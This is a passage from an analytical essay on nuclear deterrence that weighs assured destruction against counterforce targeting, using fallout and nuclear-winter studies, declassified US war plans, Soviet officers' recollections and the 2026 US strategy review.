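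Using the lower figures changes the assessment of China's old arsenal. Glaser and Fetter estimated that the 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities in 2015 had the destructive potential of 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. Before an attack, that was enough for assured destruction if the requirement is 40 such warheads, but not if it is 200. If it is 40, the United States would have had to eliminate about half of China's potential to deny it assured destruction, which Glaser and Fetter thought American forces could easily do.

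Another estimate suggests that 40 is too low. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, calculated that 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons would kill 20 percent of Americans outright. Those weapons have a total yield of 100 megatons and would do about as much blast damage as 215 one-megaton warheads. Depending on the measure, that is between two and a half and five times as much destructive power as in the estimate of 40. Targeting may explain part of the difference, since Toon and colleagues spaced the explosions at least 15.5 kilometres apart, which left large gaps between them.

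If Russian submarine warheads have a yield of 100 kilotons, killing a fifth of Americans would take two fully loaded submarines by the lower estimate and about ten, nearly the whole Russian fleet, by the higher one.

### The optimists' case

The American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Richard Ned Lebow agreed with Bundy that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. Their argument does not require leaders to be unusually cautious. In the scoring model used earlier, the benefit of disarming a rival was a tenth as large as the harm from full retaliation, so a 9 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter an unprovoked attack. If the harm from losing several cities is 100 times the benefit of disarming the rival, a 1 percent chance is enough. The second ratio seems more realistic for most disputes between nuclear powers.

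A leader who plans only a limited war also has to worry about losing control of it. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of four books on nuclear strategy, argues that the risk of unintended escalation still restrains countries that are vulnerable to each other's weapons, even if they keep competing.

These arguments explain fairly well why no country launches a nuclear attack on an ordinary day, but they depend on the assumption that a potential attacker can stay safe by doing nothing.

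### When a leader expects to be attacked

Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work in the worst circumstances too. According to Press, they worry about an intense crisis or a war in which the enemy may be enraged and desperate. A leader in that position may see no safe choice.

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's projections for 1964 can replace the invented scores in the earlier model. The subcommittee projected 93 million American deaths if the Soviet Union struck first and 63 million if the United States did. Suppose a president cares only about American lives, and that nobody dies if he waits and the Soviet Union doesn't attack.

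| Perceived chance of a Soviet attack | Expected American deaths if he waits | Expected American deaths if he strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 million | 63 million |
| 50% | 47 million | 63 million |
| 68% | 63 million | 63 million |
| 95% | 88 million | 63 million |

The president's only gain from striking first is a smaller disaster. Striking first looks better than waiting only if he thinks an attack is more than about 68 percent likely (63 million deaths if he strikes first, divided by 93 million if he is attacked first). If he thinks an attack is 95 percent likely, striking first appears to save 25 million lives on average.

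But he may be wrong about the 95 percent. If the true chance is 20 percent, waiting would lead to 19 million deaths on average, and striking first would lead to 44 million more than that. Striking first also makes a catastrophe certain. A president who thinks like Bundy might reasonably prefer to wait even at 95 percent, because there is still a one in 20 chance that nobody dies.

Leaders have good reason to distrust such estimates. According to the National Security Archive, a first strike was never part of Soviet military doctrine, but Soviet and American leaders each feared one from the other side. The archive adds that American plans for pre-emption, and the missiles kept on high alert for them, increased the risk of an accidental war. *Two Myths about Counterforce* (Acton, 2023) describes a similar danger today, in which Russia or China, afraid of losing its nuclear forces during a conventional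 war, might use a few nuclear weapons first to frighten the United States into stopping.

In this kind of crisis, the share of a force that survives can matter more than its size. Suppose a country has 20 weapons and would use them all on cities, destroying one city with each.

| Weapons that survive a first strike | Cities lost by waiting, if the attack comes | Cities lost by striking first | Striking first is better if the attack is |
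|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 20 | 1 | more than 5% likely |
| 10 of 20 | 20 | 10 | more than 50% likely |
| 18 of 20 | 20 | 18 | more than 90% likely |

A small, well-hidden force therefore gives a frightened enemy less reason to strike than the much larger Soviet force of 1964 did. This supports assured retaliation much more strongly than it supports building thousands of weapons. It also shows the main weakness of existential deterrence, because an arsenal that would probably lose 19 of its 20 weapons gives an enemy reason to attack as soon as war seems even moderately likely. Larger arsenals are more useful against an ambitious leader, who might accept the loss of 18 cities for something he badly wanted.

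Air University Press's review of *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* reports that Lieber and Press reject existential and minimum deterrence because nuclear weapons must deter in a crisis as well as in peacetime. The arithmetic supports their position where the force is vulnerable, but it does not show that retaliation must destroy a whole society to deter an attack.

### Fallout from a strike on silos

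Some writers argue that even a perfect disarming strike would be a disaster because of the radioactive fallout from ground bursts. *Limited Nuclear War*, a 1976 Scientific American article by Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, mapped how March winds would spread fallout from attacks on American missile bases.

*Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) did the same for China's three new silo fields. It simulated two 300-kiloton ground bursts at each of 270 silos, using the weather for every day of 2021. Each explosion produced a cloud more than 14 kilometres tall, and most of the radioactivity rose high enough for fast winds to carry it east towards China's large cities.

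| Deaths in China from acute radiation sickness | Average day | Worst day |
|---|---|---|
| People take shelter | 4.6 million | 13.9 million |
| People do not take shelter | 17.9 million | 46.6 million |

The attack on the Ordos field, 700 kilometres west of Beijing, would cause about 70 percent of the deaths. The fallout would also reach American allies. In South Korea it would kill an average of 6,000 people if they took shelter, and 230,000 on the worst day.

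The largest uncertainty is how high the warheads would explode, because the low-fallout attack that Lieber and Press describe depends on airbursts. Philippe and Stepanov calculate that detonating warheads just above very hard silos would produce, on average, about half as much local fallout as ground bursts. Deaths would not necessarily fall by half, because a person who would have received several times the lethal dose would still receive a lethal one. Using 100-kiloton W76-1 warheads would cut the fallout by about another two-thirds. Even so, an attack on hundreds of hard silos would probably kill a great many civilians.

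Those civilians would mostly be Chinese, however, and the simulation predicts no deaths in the United States. It covers only the first two days of fallout and leaves out later cancers and contaminated food, so some harm might spread farther. But fallout on this scale would not ruin a distant attacker. The fallout is a strong moral reason not to attack, and a political one for a country that needs South Korea and Japan as allies.

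*Under the Nuclear Cloud*, by the Brown Institute for Media Innovation and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, simulates one 800-kiloton warhead exploding at each of the 450 American silos. On average, 1 to 2 million people would die even if everyone could shelter for several days with food and water.

### Would smoke ruin the attacker?

A nuclear winter could harm the attacker too. Burning cities would produce black soot, and the hottest fires could lift it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would normally wash it out. There it could block sunlight for years. In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argue that a nuclear attack by either Russia or the United States could be suicidal even if the other side never fired back.

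The amount of soot depends heavily on what burns. The first four estimates below come from Toon and colleagues. The last applies their formula to China's new silos.

| Attack | Soot, in millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons on cities in many countries | 180 |
| 1,000 weapons of 100 kilotons on American cities | 28 |
| 144 weapons of 100 kilotons on Chinese cities | 23 |
| 500-kiloton weapons on 3,030 American targets, such as bases, refineries and harbours, but no silos | about 21 |
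| 100-kiloton weapons on 270 Chinese silos | at most about 3 |

The formula assumes that an explosion of 100 kilotons burns 87 square kilometres, and that even the emptiest land contains 8 kilograms of fuel per square metre. That is reasonable for the edge of a city but far too much for the deserts around the Chinese silos. The true figure there is probably much lower than 3 million tonnes, and scattered fires in thin vegetation would be less likely to lift their smoke into the stratosphere. (Silos surrounded by forest could be worse. Paul Crutzen and John Birks first raised the problem in 1982 by studying forest fires, according to Robock's history of the theory.)

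The argument that a first strike would be suicidal therefore depends on cities burning. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) report in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* that 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cut the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. With 150 million tonnes, about 6 billion people would starve if international trade stopped. An attack confined to desert silos would be unlikely to cause either the crop losses or the famine.

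A real disarming strike would be hard to confine in this way. Acton points out that the headquarters of China's missile force is in Beijing and Russia's national defence control centre is in central Moscow. One Russian mobile missile base is within 30 kilometres of the centre of Novosibirsk, a city of 1.6 million. The attack on 3,030 American targets did not aim at cities but still destroyed half of the country's urban area. But it covered many more kinds of target than a disarming strike would need to, so 21 million tonnes is probably too high for an attack on nuclear forces alone.

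Scientists also disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan in more detail. It found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it and predicted no nuclear winter. Robock and his co-authors objected that the simulated city had too little to burn. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* describes scientists as divided.

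The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) leaves the dispute open, finding large uncertainties about how much fuel modern cities contain, how fires would spread through rubble and how high the smoke would rise. It also criticises some earlier studies for assuming that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely, and calls for scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. Robock and colleagues cite the review to argue that severe effects are no longer in doubt, only their details. That goes too far, because the committee ran no models of its own and did not link its scenarios to particular outcomes. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

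Even if the theory of nuclear winter is right, it can deter a first strike only if leaders believe it. Robock and colleagues credit the theory with helping to persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to cut their arsenals, but Johns Hopkins APL (2023) concludes that it has had "very little—if any—impact" on American nuclear strategy. In 2024 the National Academies found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war covered blast and some fallout but left out climate effects. American planners therefore could not use those models to compare the smoke from a strike on silos with the smoke from a strike on cities.

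## Have governments acted as if a disarming strike were impossible?

Neither superpower acted as if a disarming strike were impossible. The United States kept targeting enemy nuclear forces in its war plans, and Soviet officers feared an American disarming strike long after McNamara had ruled one out. But declassified American papers suggest that after the early 1960s, few senior officials expected an attack to destroy all of the enemy's missiles.

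### The American target list

In September 1967 McNamara told an audience in San Francisco that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could acquire a first-strike capability in the foreseeable future. The war plan then in force, SIOP-63, nevertheless included an option to attack Soviet military targets before the Soviet Union fired. According to Burr and Savranskaya, SIOP-63 allowed this on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an impending attack and shaped American planning until the mid-1970s. McNamara used assured destruction to decide how many weapons to buy, but not to choose their targets.

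Richard Nixon would have liked a first-strike capability. *The Incompleteness Theorem*, a 2026 essay that defends damage limitation, quotes the record of a National Security Council meeting in February 1969. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would support a missile defence that could provide such a capability at a feasible cost, "destabilizing or not". Nixon said it wouldn't bother him either. But the council concluded that the United States probably could not regain the advantage it had held in 1962.

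James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary from 1973, had foreseen the problem as a RAND analyst in 1962. He expected the Soviet Union to protect enough weapons to retaliate, and thought the United States would then have to threaten small, measured attacks. But he wondered how long the American public would tolerate a contest that had reached the "city-swapping stage". In his 1974 guidance to military planners, he asked for limited options and, in case those failed to control escalation, an option to "neutralize the Soviet nuclear threat to the United States".

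In that attack, undamaged American forces on full alert would aim at least one warhead at every Soviet ICBM site, medium-range missile site, bomber base and missile submarine base. They would spare cities so that Soviet leaders still had something to lose. The guidance required this minimum even where planners could not expect a high chance of destroying the target. Even in 1985, one Minuteman warhead had only about an even chance of destroying a hard silo. The 1974 option therefore looks like an attempt to reduce Soviet retaliation as far as possible, and it made most sense if the United States fired first.

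Jimmy Carter entered office with doubts about large arsenals and ordered a review of targeting. The review found that nothing was likely to restore the advantage the United States had held in the early 1960s, but recommended keeping "a substantial hard target capability" because it might improve the outcome of a war or complicate Soviet calculations. In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which put more emphasis on targeting Soviet military forces, command posts and leaders, and called for the ability to find and attack new targets during a war.

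Ronald Reagan's Directive 13 of 1981 kept this approach. Acton notes that its targets included Soviet leaders and the Soviet economy, though the president could hold back those attacks to encourage Moscow to stop fighting. The directive was still in force when Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan's administration was also planning to hunt Soviet missile submarines and mobile launchers, and researching a national missile defence.

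Nuclear forces stayed on the American target list after the Cold War. The most recent war plan that the government has even partly declassified, from 2009, had four target categories: military forces, weapons of mass destruction, leaders and war-supporting infrastructure. In 2013 the Obama administration said publicly that it would keep significant counterforce capabilities and would not rely on threatening cities. This policy rejected one of the two rules in Rowen's account of MAD, which was to aim at people instead of weapons.

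### The 2026 strategy review

The Trump administration may now give less weight to damage limitation in its review of nuclear strategy, according to an NBC News report cited in the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, head of US Strategic Command, previewed the review, which favours more options for limited nuclear use. Colby said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". His statement comes close to accepting mutual vulnerability with China, which American governments have usually refused to do.

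The United States has not yet decided to give up counterforce. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, which wants the counterforce requirement abolished, reports that Colby wants to de-emphasise it but not necessarily eliminate it. Neither official said whether the long-range force would grow. Congress has meanwhile paid for reopening missile tubes on American submarines and ordered plans for adding warheads to the Minuteman. One congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more out of line with Trump's stated position.

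### What Soviet officers remembered

The Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed senior Soviet officers and weapons officials around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, and completed its study in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya report that virtually all had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Some of their evidence came from satellite photographs of American missile silos, which were fairly close together and had little protection overhead. Soviet commanders concluded that such exposed missiles must be meant for a first strike. American officials, meanwhile, feared a Soviet attack on the same silos.

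The interviews suggest that Soviet leaders were wary of war. At an exercise in 1972, they heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when asked to press a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise. Even after the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, the officers interviewed did not consider the balance stable.

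The officers said that Soviet doctrine never included a first strike, but they did not count pre-emption, which meant attacking an enemy that was preparing to launch. The usual definition of a first strike includes pre-emption. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, opposed pre-emption so strongly that he forbade anyone to discuss it, yet it remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. BDM criticised American officials for underestimating this danger, because American moves in a crisis could have provoked the attack they were meant to prevent.

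These recollections may be unreliable, because the officers had good reason to present their own side as defensive and they disagreed with one another. One general said the Soviet Union had stopped work on a fully automatic launch system, while others said it had deployed one for use in crises. Several blamed the size of the arsenal on the arms industry, which they said built weapons the armed forces did not want and resisted cuts to protect jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded.

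BDM argued that interviews can reveal why leaders made a decision, which documents rarely do. The interviews are most convincing where the Soviet interviewees said something unflattering about themselves, as they did on pre-emption, or where other records agree. Their claim that they feared an American first strike is self-serving, but it also fits Soviet efforts to harden silos and launch missiles faster.

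### Why the competition continued

The American political scientist Robert Jervis thought continued counterforce planning was a mistake, and Charles Glaser has made a similar case. In their view, once each country can destroy the other whatever happens, more accurate missiles protect neither and only make both more afraid. Jervis thought governments had carried over habits from conventional war, in which a country protects itself by defeating the enemy's forces.

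Green and Long, and Lieber and Press, think the competition makes more sense if leaders doubted that the stalemate was secure. A government that can retaliate today may still fear that a rival will learn to find its submarines or mobile launchers in ten years. That fear gives it reason to protect its own forces and to look for weaknesses in the rival's.

Leaders could also want an advantage without hoping to disarm an adversary. In letters published by Green and colleagues, Green and Long describe a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest in taking risks, in which a country that might survive an all-out war as a "functioning, if brutalized, society" can take more risk than one that would not. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave a similar reason for wanting options that the Soviets might think favoured the United States. Nixon suggested in 1969 that if the United States could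 defend its cities, it could more credibly threaten a first strike on behalf of its allies.

These explanations predict different things about what leaders said in private:

| Explanation | What private records should contain | What the available records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders failed to grasp MAD | Confidence that a first strike could bring victory | Nixon's council and Carter's review both doubted that the old advantage could return |
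| Leaders doubted that MAD was secure | Fear for their own forces, or hope of defeating the enemy's | Strong Soviet fears; American hopes of partial success |
| Leaders wanted leverage in a crisis | Discussion of threats, allies and resolve | Explicit statements by Nixon and Brown |
| Military services and arms makers wanted weapons | Weapons that political leaders or commanders had not asked for | Soviet testimony; the Strategic Air Command's request for 10,000 Minutemen |

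The American records best fit the view that leaders were seeking leverage, while the Soviet testimony points to a mixture of fear and industrial pressure. Neither supports the idea that leaders simply failed to understand their own vulnerability. But Jervis and Glaser could still be right that the leverage was worth too little to justify the cost and danger. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain American choices about nuclear weapons.

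Historians cannot settle whether the leverage was real without records of a crisis in which a government backed down because it thought its nuclear forces were vulnerable. *The Incompleteness Theorem* argues that American counterforce probably deterred Soviet leaders from starting crises late in the Cold War. That is possible, but the absence of a crisis has many other explanations. Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist who defends nuclear superiority, writes in the exchange with Glaser and Fetter that no nuclear-armed state has ever made a military threat to force concessions from one with a superior arsenal. Khrushchev's demands over Berlin in 1961 look like an exception, because the United States was then far ahead. Kroenig's claim therefore depends on how one classifies such cases.

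Dallas Boyd finds another inconsistency in American behaviour. Leaders call a single act of nuclear terrorism intolerable, yet they maintain forces suited to pre-emptive strikes, after which the enemy might retaliate with many weapons. Boyd infers that they will tolerate some retaliation. However, a leader might consider pre-emption only when convinced that an attack was coming anyway, so these forces are weak evidence of what the United States would risk in peacetime.

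### Should the United States stop targeting nuclear forces?

Acton and two colleagues have proposed that the United States stop targeting enemy leaders, nuclear forces and the systems that command those forces. Acton would instead target conventional forces and war-supporting industry, with options ranging from a strike on one isolated base to attacks that would destroy the enemy as a functioning state. He argues that a first strike on Russia or China would be futile, and that fear of one could provoke early nuclear use.

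Acton can consistently call these attacks both futile and dangerous because Russia and China cannot be sure that the attacks would fail. If they knew an attack would fail, they would have little to fear from it. If someone found a way to track submarines, his argument that the attacks are futile would weaken and his argument that they are dangerous would strengthen.

Keith Payne, John Harvey, Franklin Miller and Robert Soofer, all former officials, defend the present approach. They argue that deliberately destroying cities would be immoral and illegal, and that the United States can deter authoritarian leaders only by threatening what they value most, including their military power, their political control and possibly their lives. They quote General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in 1986, who said, "I will not fire a nuclear weapon into a city."

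Acton replies that Rogers was almost certainly talking about West German cities, which he would have been defending. The American plan for a full-scale war included many Soviet targets inside cities. Acton estimates that if the United States attacked everything on Payne and his colleagues' list today, it might kill tens of millions of Russians and plausibly more than 100 million Chinese. He argues persuasively that counterforce would not spare cities in a large war. His alternative might not spare them either, though he would tell planners to keep expected deaths no higher than under existing plans.

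Under his proposal, a president who was certain of an imminent attack would still have no plan for reducing it. Kroenig argues in the letters by Green and colleagues that damage limitation is a matter of degree, and that saving millions of Americans matters even if China can always retaliate. He would accept China's ability to retaliate but keep a larger American force. Glaser and Fetter answer that the survivors of an all-out war might face famine and disease, that even modest success could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade, and that the effort would make war more likely.

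The last of these objections matters most. In the 1964 projections, striking first lowered American deaths from 93 million to 63 million. If damage limitation reduced the toll of any all-out war by the same proportion, it would save lives on average only as long as pursuing it raised the chance of such a war by less than roughly 48 percent (93 divided by 63 is about 1.48). If the chance had been one in 1,000 a year, damage limitation would stop being worthwhile at about 1.5 in 1,000, and nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war that precisely.

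Analysts disagree about whether damage limitation makes war more or less likely. Green and Long think it could discourage China from starting a crisis. They also accuse Glaser and Fetter of contradicting themselves by arguing that the threat of limited American retaliation is enough to deter China from using a few nuclear weapons, but that American counterforce would frighten China into using them early. Glaser and Fetter reply that China would probably be deterred, but perhaps not if it were losing a war over something it valued very highly. The fear of losing its nuclear forces could then push it to act sooner. This answers the charge, but leaves open how often such a situation would arise.

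Ben Bahney and Braden Soper modelled a crisis in which one side has less at stake, as the United States might in a war near China. In their model, when only that side improves its ability to limit damage, it becomes more likely to prevail, but a large nuclear exchange also becomes more likely. *The Incompleteness Theorem* cites this result in favour of damage limitation, though a critic could fairly cite the higher risk of a large exchange as an argument against it.

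The same essay raises a stronger objection to Colby's preference for limited options. In his May 2026 speech *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby accepts that an adversary fighting near its own territory may care more about the outcome, and he says that contests over who can endure more pain tend to favour the side with more at stake. Limited nuclear attacks could easily become such a contest. But a counterforce attack would help only if it greatly reduced the adversary's ability to retaliate, which is increasingly doubtful against China.

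In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, Acton and Panda (2026) trace the dispute to a premise of current American strategy, that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war. If the premise is true, China's build-up is quickly reducing the power of the American arsenal, and the United States should build more weapons, though they think it is badly prepared for an arms race. If the premise is false, the build-up does not reduce that power, and more American weapons would bring no benefit. Kroenig's position falls between these, since a country can reduce its losses without winning. According to Panda's *Logics of Arming* (2026), one proposition of the mainstream American view is that the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons has "some relationship" to their numbers and types. Much of the debate over the size of the arsenal is about how strong that relationship is.

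The case for dropping counterforce is weaker for North Korea. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* treats it separately from Russia and China because North Korea has no secure second strike. The United States could therefore keep a counterforce plan for North Korea and give up the much larger ones for Russia and China.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People often credit mutual assured destruction for this, but it existed between the United States and the Soviet Union only from about 1964. The table shows the chance of avoiding nuclear war in the 62 years since then if the risk had been the same every year.

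| Chance of nuclear war in any one year | Chance of 62 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The record is good evidence against an average risk of 5 percent a year or more. It is little help in distinguishing a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, although over a century the first means about a 10 percent chance of nuclear war and the second about 63 percent. The risk also varied over time, and a few weeks of crisis may have contributed more of it than decades of calm.

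It is even harder to say how much MAD contributed to the peace, because the United States also held back from attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and China for decades afterwards, when neither could count on being able to retaliate. American leaders may have feared even one bomb on one city, been unwilling to kill millions of people, or seen nothing worth a war. MAD may have made them more cautious after 1964.

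The years of peace also cannot show that a disarming strike would have failed. No government has attempted one against a nuclear-armed state, so there is no record of how many weapons would have survived one.
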